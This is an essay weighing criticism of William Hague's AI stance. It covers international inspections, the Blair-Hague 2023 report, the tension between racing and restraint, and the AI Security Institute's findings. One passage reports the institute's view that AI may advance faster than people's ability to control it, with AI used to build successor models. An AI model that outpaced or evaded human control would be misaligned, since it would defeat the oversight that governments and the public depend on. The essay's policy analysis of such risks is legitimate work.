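Ashby thought the principle in Hague's June 2026 column came "too late and too gently", and wanted verification, inspections and an international framework in place before AI became impossible to control.

"Too late" is unfair to Hague if it refers to his whole record. He backed a UN framework and an international regulator in June 2023, three years before the column and a year before the 2024 conference speech on AI and the laws of war that Ashby cites. Blair and Hague's 2023 report is also more specific than Ashby's article, which doesn't explain what inspectors would inspect. The report at least proposed a threshold for reporting training runs.

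The complaint that Hague was too gentle is fairer. A minister could agree that technology should make people happier and still not know which law to pass. By then Hague had also spent more than a year supporting plans to adopt AI faster, without repeating the 2023 report's suggestions about bans or a coordinated slowdown. Ashby reported little of the column, so it may contain firmer requests.

### Can a country race and show restraint?

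Part of Hague's programme avoids the conflict, because a government can employ people who understand the best models, and give them enough chips to test those models, without building anything more powerful itself. An MP writing in PoliticsHome proposed another compatible measure, a "kill switch" power to protect critical infrastructure from dangerous AI, but admitted it has limits.

Other proposals are hard to reconcile. The 2023 report recommended that Britain attract AI companies with lighter rules than the European Union's and also regulate them well. A government that depends on those companies for growth will find it harder to delay their products. Safety research can also speed up the race, because AI that follows instructions reliably is more useful to customers.

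The AI Security Institute could supply some of the evidence needed to settle the question. If it finds a serious danger in a new model and the company delays the release, staying close to the front will have given Britain some control, but if the company goes ahead and ministers can do nothing, Britain will have gained only knowledge. It also matters whether safety methods are catching up with what AI can do. According to Byrne's transcript, the institute's November 2026 letter reported evidence that companies are speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. Burnham said the institute believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. That favours Browne's view that governments need more time, which better testing alone will not give them.

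Governments could also test whether a slowdown is enforceable. Two or more could let inspectors into their data centres to search for a large training run that the operators had deliberately hidden. If inspectors could reliably find such runs, even rivals could agree to slow down, and Hague's claim that nobody can stop the race would be much weaker. If they could not, a ban would mainly restrain the countries that meant to obey it.
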